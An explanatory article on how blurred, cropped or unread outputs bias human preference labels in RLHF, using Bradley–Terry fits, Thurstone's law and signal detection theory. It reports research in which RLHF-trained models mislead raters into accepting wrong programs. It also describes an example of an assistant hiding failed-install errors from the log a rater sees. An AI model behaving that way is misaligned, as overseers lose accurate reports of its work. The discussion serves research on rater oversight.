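# How human preference labels shift when raters see degraded or incomplete outputs

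## Preference labels and what raters cannot see

A preference label records which of two AI outputs a person, called the rater, judged better. Developers of chatbots, coding assistants and image generators collect these labels and train their systems to produce what raters favour. Raters often judge an output without seeing all of it. They may be shown a blurred picture, a shortened text or a log with gaps, or they may not have time to finish a long answer. These limits can make labels less reliable and can also shift them in a consistent direction.

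Suppose a rater has ten minutes to compare two AI-written programs that should read a shop's transactions and report the largest daily total. Program A is correct. Program B starts its running maximum at zero, so it gives a wrong answer whenever refunds exceed sales on every day in the file. The rater tries three small files of ordinary sales, and both programs pass. The rater picks B because it is shorter and has clearer comments. The label records B as better than A but does not show that the rater never tested a file in which refunds exceed sales every day.

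In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had ten engineering and computer science students judge whether a model's programs were correct before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method of training on preference labels. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark has about 34 per problem. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from the model before RLHF and 47.9% after it.

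The rise after RLHF is disputed. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts and capped the length of programs, which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. The post does not include a rerun of the study with human raters. Its criticism applies much less to the starting figure, which was measured before the model had any RLHF. Experienced Python programmers, given ten minutes per program, passed nearly three in ten of that model's wrong programs.

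### How labels train a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs that score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside training on example answers and on tasks that a computer can check. Lambert credits RLHF mainly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

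In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people recruited online saw two answers to one of their own past queries side by side and chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". The researchers kept only the 291 pairs with a clear preference, because slight preferences had proved unstable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard training dataset as a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. This format does not record what the rater looked at or for how long.

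To turn these choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equivalently, the log odds of preferring A equal r(A) − r(B). If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9, the difference is 1.1, e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the probability of preferring A is 1/1.33, or about 75%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 would give the same probability, so the scores have no natural zero.

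To fit the scores, the developer looks for the values that make the observed labels most probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences. Let p be the model's current probability that a rater prefers A. Each label for A pushes the score gap up in proportion to 1 − p, and each label for B pushes it down in proportion to p. If 75 of 100 raters chose A and p is still 0.5, the upward push is 75 × 0.5 = 37.5 and the downward push is 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, so the gap widens. At p = 0.75, both pushes equal 18.75 and the gap stops moving. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general result that training adjusts the model's win probabilities until they match the win rates among human raters. Because the procedure matches only these win rates, if 75 of 100 raters choose the program with the refund error, its fitted score will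 be 1.1 higher than the other program's.

In practice, a pair rarely gets 100 labels. The widely used Helpful-Harmless dataset has one rater per pair (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing How Annotators Think*). A reward model therefore pools labels across similar pairs and learns regularities, such as raters' general preference for short programs with clear comments.

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule for choosing what to write. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the goal as balancing high expected reward against distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this step. The distance term limits how far the policy moves but does not correct errors in the reward scores. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the labels,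 so any error in the labels affects the policy directly.

### The full-information label

Calling a label wrong requires a standard to compare it with. The natural standard is the full-information label, the one the same rater would give after seeing and checking everything relevant. In the opening example, this is the choice the rater would make after running both programs on a file full of refunds.

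The words "the same rater" matter because people differ in taste. A rater who likes terse code and one who likes long explanations may keep disagreeing however much each of them sees. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Disagreement between reasonable raters is a difference in values, but rewarding a confident wrong answer is usually a mistake by the rater's own standards, since most people who do so would take the label back on learning that the answer was wrong.

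The level of agreement between raters does not show whether they differ in taste or read carelessly. When de Langis and colleagues had three people label each of 1,000 pairs, agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and either cause could explain it. High agreement is not more reliable evidence, because raters who all saw the same cropped output can agree on a choice that each of them would reverse if they saw the full output.

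Full-information labels also take a lot of work. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well reward models judge the work of computer-operating AI agents, six graduate students spent about 800 hours replaying the agents' work step by step and writing down the reasons for their judgments. Three of them judged every case, and senior researchers settled disputes. Careful labels are closer to the standard than hasty ones, but they can still fall well short of it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience to criticise AI-written code. The reviewers could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about fifty minutes per example. They still caught far fewer of the deliberately inserted bugs than AI critics did, partly because they didn't know particular software libraries.

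Some relevant facts do not exist yet when the rater decides. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose products with a chatbot's help, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met their requirements, and rated the service again. With a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the average fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5. With one trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account, the average was nearly unchanged, going from 3.69 to 3.71. Participants rated single conversations rather than choosing between two, and those who bought nothing learned nothing new before the second rating. Still, the first chatbot's results show that people's ratings can change substantially within a few minutes when they learn one more fact.

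### Four information limits

An information limit is anything that keeps the rater from seeing the whole output. The simplest is a degraded view, in which everything is present but hard to see. A rater who compares two generated portraits as thumbnails, for example, may miss a sixth finger. Text can also be degraded. De Langis and colleagues blurred all the text on the screen, so raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. The researchers did this to record the raters' reading, and raters could uncover any of the text they wanted.

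Parts of the output may also be missing. Cropping can remove the edge of a picture, a length limit can cut off the end of a long answer, and a product description can omit the one attribute the buyer cares about. The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues saw a list of items with hidden features and depended on the chatbot to learn about those features. Automatic judges can also lack information. In the question-answering half of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, according to ICLR Blogposts, the reward model scored answers about a story without having the story, so it could respond to how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it.

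A different problem arises when an AI system acts and the rater sees only a record of its actions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that tries to install graphics software. In one run the installation fails and the log shows the error. In another it also fails, but the assistant has redirected error messages so that they never reach the log. A rater who reads both logs in full will probably prefer the second run. Reading more carefully would not reveal the second failure, because the log doesn't contain its error messages.

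Finally, a rater may have the material on the screen and not read it. Raters of chatbot answers tend to skip the ends, and instructions sometimes encourage partial reading. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) instructs annotators to judge long outputs mainly by the final answer, and to compare the reasoning only when the final answers are close. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), people compared customer-service conversations in an interface that keeps tool results and policy documents closed until the rater clicks on them. Raters are told that they will not need these for most pairs and that about a minute per pair should be enough. This may be sensible when the question is whether an agent was friendly. It is riskier when the question is whether the agent solved the customer's problem, since the evidence may be in a closed panel. The refund error in Program B is also a case of unread material,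 since the faulty line was on the screen the whole time.

Raters can notice some of these limits but not others. They can see blur or a text that stops mid-sentence, but a log that omits an error can look the same as one from a run without errors. Raters can try to allow for missing information, rightly or wrongly, only if they know it is missing.

### Noise and bias

Noise is error that varies from judgment to judgment and averages out over many independent labels. Some of it comes from the rater alone. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They were more consistent when they had first rated one response "much better" (74%) than when they had rated it "slightly better" (59%).

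Bias is error in a consistent direction, so averaging more labels does not remove it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied automatic test suites used as the reward in training code-writing models and found that they accept the same wrong programs every time, so rerunning them does not correct the error. Human raters vary more, but if they all try ordinary sales files and none tries refunds, their errors will be nearly as consistent.

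In two scenarios based on the earlier pair of programs, every rater with full information would choose A. In the first, the raters are hurried and erratic, and each independently picks A with probability 0.6. In the second, they all tend to overlook refunds and prefer tidy code, and each picks A with probability 0.4. The table gives the chance that a majority vote favours the flawed program B in each scenario.

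| Number of labels | Noise only (each picks A 60% of the time) | Shared bias (each picks A 40% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

More labels nearly eliminate the error in the first scenario (noise) and make it nearly certain in the second (bias). Likewise, with enough labels, the score gap in a Bradley–Terry fit settles at +0.41 in favour of A under noise and at −0.41 under bias. The direction is right under noise, but the gap is much smaller than it would be with full information. This does harm if the gap shrinks more for some kinds of pairs than for others.

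Hiding part of an output from raters can add either random noise or systematic bias to their preference labels. Cropping at a random place harms both outputs about equally over many pairs, but always removing the last paragraph favours whichever output has its mistakes there.

A second opinion is the usual check on a label, but it works better against noise than against bias. McAleese and colleagues looked at ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". A second rater working without help marked the answer down substantially in only 6% of cases, compared with 24% when an AI critic had flagged a problem and the second rater could read its criticism. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and critics sometimes invent faults that could mislead a rater. But the difference is consistent with the two unaided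 raters agreeing partly because they had missed the same things. Separating such shared errors from ordinary unreliability requires measuring how well raters tell good outputs from bad (their sensitivity) separately from how much evidence they require before approving one (their criterion).

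## Separating noise from bias with signal detection theory

### Thurstone's noisy impressions

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the mathematics of paired comparison in the 1920s, for judgments such as which of two handwriting samples is better. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that people contradict themselves when they compare the same two items again. Thurstone concluded that a judge's impression of an item's quality varies around a typical value from one look to the next, and that the judge picks whichever item seems better at that moment.

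Thurstone gave each item two numbers. The scale value S is its typical impression, and the dispersion σ is the standard deviation of the impressions around it. He defined the scale so that impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the impressions of A and B vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(σ_A² + σ_B²), which gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

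Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. When all items have the same dispersion, the formula is nearly the same as the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. But Bradley–Terry has no separate dispersion for each item, which matters when some items are harder to judge than others.

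Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gave an example with three handwriting samples. B and C are equally good and both are better than A, but C is hard to judge. Judges might prefer B to A 90 or 95% of the time and C to A only 70 or 80% of the time. Using these win rates to measure quality would rank B above C, even though judges who compare the two directly split evenly. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit all three results.

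Thurstone was willing to pool many people's judgments, provided that the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. With pooled labels, σ includes differences in taste as well as errors of perception. The formula also doesn't show whether the majority is right. Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* states that the law uses proportions of similar judgments, not correct ones. If every judge overrates neat handwriting, neat samples get higher scale values. To find such errors, a researcher needs items with known answers, which were the starting point for signal detection theory.

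### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Acoustics Today (2021) traces signal detection theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors in the 1950s. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) applied the theory to people looking for a light against a uniform background. David Green and John Swets later developed it into a general account of how people detect and discriminate stimuli, and their 1966 book became a standard reference.

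In the basic task, a rater sees one item at a time and answers yes or no, for example to whether a program is correct. Accepting a correct program is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. In studies of AI raters, the false alarm rate is often called the false positive rate. Each program gives the rater an impression of how correct it looks. Correct programs look better on average, but the impressions from correct and wrong programs overlap. The rater says yes whenever the impression exceeds a level called the criterion.

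Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong programs, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages, so a positive c means a strict judge and a negative c a lenient one. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

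The function z is the inverse of Φ and turns a percentage back into a number of standard deviations. If a rater accepts 10% of wrong programs, their criterion lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average wrong program. If the same rater accepts 60% of correct programs, the average correct program lies 0.25 standard deviations above the criterion. Adding the two distances gives d′.

The table compares this strict rater with a lenient one. Each judges equal numbers of correct and wrong programs.

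| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted (hit rate) | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong programs accepted (false alarm rate) | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 |

The judges are equally accurate and equally good at telling correct programs from wrong ones, but the lenient judge accepts four times as many wrong programs. Their equal accuracy also depends on the mix of programs. If 80% of the programs were wrong, the lenient judge's accuracy would fall to 66% and the strict judge's would rise to 84%, but neither judge's d′ or c would change.

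A false alarm rate alone cannot show why a rater approves bad work. In the study by Wen and colleagues, that rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after RLHF. If the raters had accepted 70% of the correct programs both times, d′ would have fallen from 1.06 to 0.58, meaning they had become worse at telling wrong programs from correct ones. If their acceptance of correct programs had instead risen from 70% to 84%, d′ would have stayed near 1.06, and the raters would only have become more lenient. Clearer evidence would help in the first case, and a stricter standard for approval would help in the second.

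A judge can also say "no" despite having some evidence for "yes". In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the last trial, a red line also appeared to one side. Of those who then said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% still chose the correct side when asked where the line had been, where chance was 50%. In a later experiment, the researchers also questioned people who had been shown no extra object. The hit rate was 71% and the false alarm rate 7.3%, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of 0.45, so people were fairly sensitive but reluctant to say yes. Each person had only one such trial, so these figures describe the group and may not hold for each member.

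The best criterion depends on what the judge expects and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the rule for an ideal judge, who compares how likely the impression would be from a correct item and from a wrong one. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and nine programs in ten are wrong, the judge should accept a program only when its impression is at least nine times as likely to come from a correct program as from a wrong one. The required ratio falls if rejecting a correct program is much worse than accepting a wrong one. Experiments are needed to determine whether people move their criterion when the evidence gets worse.

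### From single judgments to pairs

A rater who compares two outputs doesn't need a criterion for acceptance. Let the impression of the better output have mean d′ and the impression of the worse one have mean 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between them then has mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The rater chooses correctly whenever this difference is above zero, which happens with probability

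P(correct choice) = Φ(d′/√2)

This is Thurstone's formula with equal dispersions. For the lenient and strict judges, d′/√2 is 1.09, so each would pick the correct program in 86% of pairs containing one correct and one wrong program. Their difference in leniency does not affect this percentage.

The same calculation shows how blur or haste affects a label when it adds only noise. Suppose output A is better than output B by twice the standard deviation of a rater's impression when the view is clear.

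- With a clear view of both, raters choose A with probability Φ(2/√2), or 92%.
- If degradation doubles the noise on both outputs, the standard deviation of the difference becomes √(4 + 4) = 2.83. Since 2/2.83 is 0.71, raters choose A 76% of the time.
- If it doubles the noise on one output only, the standard deviation becomes √(4 + 1) = 2.24. Since 2/2.24 is 0.89, raters choose A 81% of the time.

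The 81% figure is the same whichever output is degraded, because the formula adds the two variances. As in the earlier voting example, noise shrinks the score gap without reversing it. With many labels, the Bradley–Terry gap would be about 2.5 with neither output degraded, 1.5 with one degraded and 1.2 with both degraded, although the true difference is the same in all three cases.

Researchers can see this effect across many pairs by plotting a psychometric function, a curve that shows how often judges give a particular answer at each strength of evidence. In Landy's example, people look for faces shown at six levels of contrast in a noisy picture. For preference labels, the horizontal axis would be the true quality gap between A and B, and the vertical axis would be the share of raters who choose A.

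| True gap in A's favour (noise units) | Clear view | Noise doubled on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 57% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 76% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 92% |

Doubling the noise stretches the curve sideways, so a gap must be twice as large to produce the same agreement. Around a gap of zero, where the curve is steepest, the slope falls from 28 to 14 percentage points per noise unit. Bias shifts the curve without changing its slope. If raters always give A an undeserved bonus of one unit, the curve crosses 50% where A is really one unit worse. The slope therefore measures sensitivity, and the crossing point measures bias.

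Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied signal detection theory to 44 language models. The models judged whether using a tool was wise, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room, and a fixed rule scored the evidence for each action from −3 to +3. Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well, 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted. On another benchmark, two models had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely chose to act and the other usually did. A smooth curve only approximated the models' responses, since no model said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1.

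### What comparison removes and what it leaves

Comparing two outputs cancels any leniency that applies equally to both, such as the half unit a rater in a good mood may add to every impression. Thurstone described this case and included a correlation r between the two impressions in the full version of his law, where the variance of their difference is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B. With the two-unit gap between A and B, a rater chooses correctly 98% of the time if r is 0.5, compared with 92% if r is zero. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which a very good sample makes its neighbour look worse and r becomes negative. He expected contrast to be slight for complex items such as handwriting, so he thought it safe to set r to zero for them.

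The order of the two items can still matter. Psychologists often show them one after the other, and *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) notes that accuracy often depends on whether the signal comes first or second. It proposes that people guess when the difference is too small to detect, and that their guesses can favour one position. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney, in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, re-analysed seventeen experiments to test whether the method is free of bias and whether the √2 in the formula holds. Landy cites their work as evidence that people often favour one interval and detect signals better in one than in the other. However, the statistics are disputed. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2011), in *Testing Equivalence with Repeated Measures*, re-analysed an earlier test of the standard model and rejected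 that test's conclusions.

Developers can deal with a simple order bias by randomising which output comes first. If output A is better than output B by 0.4 units and raters add 0.6 units to whichever they see first, they choose A 76% of the time when it comes first and 44% of the time when it comes second. With random order the average is 60%, close to the 61% that unbiased raters would give, so the order bias now acts as a little extra noise.

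Randomising position does not remove a bias for or against the more visible output, because the bias follows the output to whichever position it occupies. In the earlier example, with a two-unit gap and doubled noise on one output, raters choose A 81% of the time whichever output is degraded. If they also mark the degraded output down by one unit, they choose A 67% of the time when A is degraded and 91% when B is. If they mark it down by three units, a degraded A wins only 33% of the time, so the majority prefers the worse output.

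### Where the assumptions fail

Impressions don't have to follow a bell curve on their original scale. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, points out that the analysis still works if some stretching of the scale would make the distributions normal. Unequal spread is a bigger problem. Suppose impressions of wrong programs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while those of correct programs have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. A rater who accepts anything above 0.5 has a hit rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 31%, which gives a d′ of 1.25. If the same rater raises the threshold to 1.5, the rates become 60% and 7%, and d′ rises to 1.75. Only the rater's strictness has changed, but d′ wrongly shows an improvement in sensitivity because the formula assumes equal spread.

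To detect this, researchers need more than one pair of hit and false alarm rates. They can get several pairs by asking for confidence ratings and treating each level of confidence as a separate criterion. Plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Swets explains that on axes marked in z units, equal spread produces a straight line with a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and for the two instruction-tuned models it was below the value of about 0.8 typical of human recognition memory. When the spreads differ, the area under the ordinary ROC curve is a safer measure than d′. Landy shows that it still equals the share of correct choices in paired comparison.

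The formulas also assume that a judge's criterion stays constant. Landy cites experiments in which it drifted within a block of trials. Drift makes a judge seem less sensitive. If the criterion of the strict judge above varied from program to program with a standard deviation of 1, the measured d′ would fall from 1.53 to about 1.09. Paired comparison avoids this problem because it needs no criterion for acceptance.

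Signal detection theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees, which may be the assumption that fits preference labels worst. Landy describes an alternative, the threshold model, in which a judge either detects something or does not, and a judge who detects nothing can only guess or fall back on habit. Finding the refund error in Program B is much like this. Suppose three raters in ten find it and choose A, while the other seven miss it and choose B. Fitting Thurstone's formula to these labels gives B an advantage of 0.74 noise units. Making the error more serious would not change the result, because the seven raters who chose B don't know it exists.

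## Whether people adjust their standards when evidence is poor

A rater who knows that the view is poor can change how much evidence they require before saying yes, be less sure of their answer, or both. Vision researchers have tested whether people do either, mostly using faint striped patches called gratings because researchers can control how visible they are.

How far the criterion should move depends on the task. Lee, Denison and Ma (2023), in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*, give the formula for the most accurate judge. Suppose that wrong programs give an average impression of 0 and correct ones an average of μ, that the noise has standard deviation σ, and that a share p of the programs is correct. The best criterion is then

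k = μ/2 − (σ²/μ) × ln(p / (1 − p))

If half the programs are correct, the last term is zero and the best criterion is the midpoint, however noisy the impressions are. If nine in ten are wrong and μ is 2, the best criterion is 2.1 when σ is 1 and 5.4 when σ is 2. When σ is 2, the judge should reject almost everything, because few impressions are strong enough to outweigh the expectation that a program is wrong. A judge who kept the criterion at 2.1 would accept 15% of wrong programs, compared with 2% when σ is 1.

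### The fixed-criterion account

According to the fixed-criterion account, people keep the same criterion when their impressions become noisier. Suppose a participant says "yes, there is a grating" whenever the impression exceeds 1, and empty patches give impressions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The participant then reports a grating in 16% of empty patches, which is the false alarm rate. If the standard deviation doubles and the criterion stays at 1, the false alarm rate rises to 31%.

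Lee and colleagues trace this account to experiments by Gorea and Sagi around 2000. People's false alarm rates for a faint patch changed when a second patch with a different contrast appeared beside it. Gorea and Sagi concluded that people who watch several things at once cannot keep a separate criterion for each.

In 2011, Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues applied the idea to attention, in an experiment that Lee and colleagues re-examine. Participants saw four patches, one in each quarter of the screen, and a cue told them which diagonal pair to attend to. They then reported whether a grating had appeared, sometimes in the attended pair and sometimes in the other. The researchers adjusted the contrast until sensitivity (d′) was about the same for both pairs, but participants still showed a more lenient criterion for the unattended pair. Rahnev and colleagues proposed that participants applied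 a single criterion to both pairs, and that their impressions of the unattended pair were noisier and so exceeded it more often.

Researchers call this pattern subjective inflation. *Defending subjective inflation* (Knotts, Michel and Odegaard, 2020) defines it as a difference in people's subjective reports between two conditions in which they perform equally well. The name reflects the idea that people overestimate how well they see things they are not attending to or looking at directly.

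In *A decisional account of subjective inflation of visual perception at the periphery*, Solovey, Graney and Lau (2014) looked for the same pattern in peripheral vision. Four people each completed 2,160 trials. On each trial, one patch appeared at the centre of gaze and another 12 degrees away, and an arrow then showed which patch to report on. Each patch contained a grating half the time, and the researchers again adjusted contrast to equalise sensitivity. Participants reported a grating on about 60% of peripheral trials and about 40% of central ones. In the best-fitting model, the criterion was 1.2 at both locations, while the noise was 1 in the periphery and 0.7 at the centre. Those values imply false alarm rates of about 12% in the periphery and 4% at the centre.

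Seven people then did a version in which a low tone followed every wrong answer about the peripheral patch, but the tone did not significantly reduce the bias. In another version, also with seven people, the researchers made the peripheral patch eight times larger instead of raising its contrast, and the difference between the two locations disappeared. This suggests that better evidence can reduce the bias even when feedback on errors does not, but the direct test of whether size had changed the bias was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

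The same research group later asked people in a driving simulator to detect particular colours in pedestrians' clothing. According to *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* (Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi, 2021), participants were again more lenient about places they were not attending to. The bias therefore also occurs in busier scenes than a screen with a few patches.

### Evidence that people do adjust

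Lee and colleagues show that the 2011 results fit a moving criterion just as well as a fixed one. In the table, attended patches have a noise of 1, and a grating in them gives an average impression of 2. Unattended patches have a noise of 2, but higher contrast raises the average impression of a grating to 4, so d′ is 2 in every row.

| | Criterion | False alarms | Hits | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
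| Attended | 1 | 16% | 84% | 0 |
| Unattended, criterion unchanged | 1 | 31% | 93% | −0.50 |
| Unattended, criterion partly adjusted | 1.41 | 24% | 90% | −0.29 |
| Unattended, criterion fully adjusted | 2 | 16% | 84% | 0 |

A participant who partly adjusts looks lenient, just like one who does not adjust at all. The experiment cannot distinguish them because it yields only two measurements, d′ and c, for three unknowns: the noise, the average impression of a grating, and the criterion.

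A better test needs a stimulus whose scale the experimenter knows and a task in which extra noise makes it worthwhile to move the criterion. Lee and colleagues recommend a task in which people see a tilted pattern and decide whether it came from a narrow or a broad range of tilts, both centred on horizontal. If the ranges have standard deviations of 3 and 12 degrees, a judge whose impressions of tilt have a noise of 2 degrees should answer "broad" for any tilt more than about 6 degrees from horizontal. If the noise rises to 6 degrees, that boundary should move to about 9. When Denison, Ma and others varied attention in such a task in 2018, participants moved their boundaries in the right direction.

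In other experiments, people used different criteria for clear and noisy conditions, but the difference was smaller than it should have been, which researchers call criterion attraction. In one of these experiments, participants who knew how the experiment worked came closer to the best criteria. Lee and colleagues conclude that the fixed-criterion model is "poorly tenable". However, the 2018 task used patterns that were easy to see, while the inflation experiments used barely visible ones. Lee and colleagues also say that no one has yet developed a detection task that meets their requirements.

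People who only partly adjust their standards would still make too many false alarms, and warnings may not prevent this. In an abstract in Vision Sciences Society's *Decision Making* (2025), Brian Odegaard and colleagues report that participants made more false alarms in the parts of a very wide display they weren't attending to. The bias persisted even when participants received feedback after each trial or were told about it beforehand.

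People in the inattentional blindness experiments by Nartker and colleagues were reluctant to report an object that they had partly seen, so inattention does not always make people lenient. They had no reason to expect an object, whereas participants in the grating experiments knew that a target would appear on about half the trials. This difference may explain why the two groups had opposite biases. If so, a rater who expects errors and one who expects none could respond differently to the same poor view.

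### Seeing or deciding

Researchers also disagree about whether inflation changes what people see or only what they report. *Deflating inflation* (Abid, 2019) argues that a lenient criterion may be part of a decision people make after seeing. Inflation's resistance to feedback does not rule this out, because superstitions and prejudices also resist correction, and they are not perceptual. Abid adds that confidence is a poor guide to experience, since a student who has just read Descartes may doubt every perception and still see normally.

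Knotts and colleagues reply that religious or racial biases are unlikely to affect judgments about faint gratings. They compare inflation to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who have measured them. They also cite an experiment in which changing the excitability of the primary visual cortex shifted the criterion in a detection task without changing sensitivity. This shows that a criterion can shift at an early stage of vision, but not that inflation arises there. Knotts and colleagues accept that no current experiment settles the matter directly, and they defend their view as the best available explanation.

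A label would be the same in either case, since it records only the answer. The dispute matters more for remedies. Training might remove the bias if it lies in a later decision, but if it lies in perception, raters would have to learn to correct for an impression that continued to mislead them.

### Confidence when the view is poor

Toscani and colleagues found that people had too little confidence in what they saw poorly, which contradicts another prediction of the theory of inflation, that they will be too confident. Fifteen students judged which way a grating tilted, once at the centre of gaze and once 30 degrees to the side, and then said which answer was more likely to be right. When accuracy was equal, they trusted the central answer more. They trusted both equally only when the peripheral answer was far more accurate, with an average difference about as large as that between 60% and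 99% correct.

Participants might have based their confidence on the size or contrast of the gratings. To check, Toscani and colleagues enlarged the peripheral grating and shrank the central one, so that the peripheral grating now needed less contrast. Ten new students were still underconfident about the peripheral grating. They suggest that their results may differ from earlier ones because participants attended to both locations and because no other shapes crowded the gratings.

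The task also matters. Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025), in *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, asked people to classify scenes as desert, beach, mountain or forest from either only the middle of each picture or only its surroundings. When accuracy was equal, people were more confident in their answers when they saw the surroundings. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, note that peripheral vision is good at taking in a whole scene but bad at fine detail. They suggest that people's confidence reflects what central and peripheral vision are each usually good for.

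In some conditions, people accurately judge how noisy their own perception is. At the 2025 Vision Sciences Society meeting, Luhe Li and Michael Landy described an experiment in which participants marked where a blob had flashed for 33 milliseconds, then set a range around their mark. A narrower range earned more points, but a range that missed the blob earned none. Participants set wider ranges when the blob was further from the centre of gaze. A model that assumed participants knew their own noise predicted these ranges better than one that assumed they only widened them with distance. At the same meeting, Odegaard's group reported that confidence fell towards the edge of vision even when accuracy was equal, although Odegaard had helped to develop the theory of inflation.

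Inflation could also come from a mistaken belief. Lee and colleagues point out that even a judge who weighs the evidence perfectly could produce the 2011 results, if the judge had wrong beliefs about how stimuli give rise to impressions. One such belief would be an underestimate of the judge's own noise. A short calculation shows how much this could raise confidence. Suppose that left-tilted gratings give an average impression of −1 and right-tilted ones an average of +1, that both are equally common, and that the impression on one trial is 2. The probability that the grating tilts right is

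P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × 2/σ²))

If σ is 2, this is 73%. A participant who believes that σ is 1 will be 98% sure, and one who realises that the view is poor but puts σ at 1.5 will be 86% sure. The answer is "right" in all three cases, but the confidence is too high in the last two. On this account, people can allow for poor evidence and still be overconfident if they underestimate how poor it is. Li and Landy's experiment suggests that people avoid this mistake with a single blob on an empty screen, which is much simpler than the crowded or unattended displays that produced overconfidence.

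### "I saw no error, so there is none"

Raters usually approve a program because they have found no errors, without proof that there are none. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that such judgments depend on what people believe about their own abilities. In Mazor's example, a shopper smells no durian, a fruit with a very strong odour, and concludes that the shop has none. The shopper then sniffs a mandarin to make sure, which provides no information about durians but shows that the shopper's nose is working.

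The same reasoning applies when raters search for errors. Suppose half of all programs contain an error and a rater never reports an error that isn't there. If the rater catches 90% of errors, a program that passes still has a 9% chance of containing one. If the rater catches only 30%, the chance is 41%. A rater who catches 30% but believes they catch 90% will be 91% sure that a program that passes has no error, when the actual chance is 59%.

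In laboratory tasks, people are usually slower and less confident when they say that something is absent than when they say it is present, even when they are right. They also seem to use knowledge of their own abilities to judge that something is absent. Mazor describes an experiment in which people searched for a red dot. When all the dots were blue, they quickly and correctly said that there was no red dot, even on the first trial, before any practice, so they apparently already knew that a red dot would stand out.

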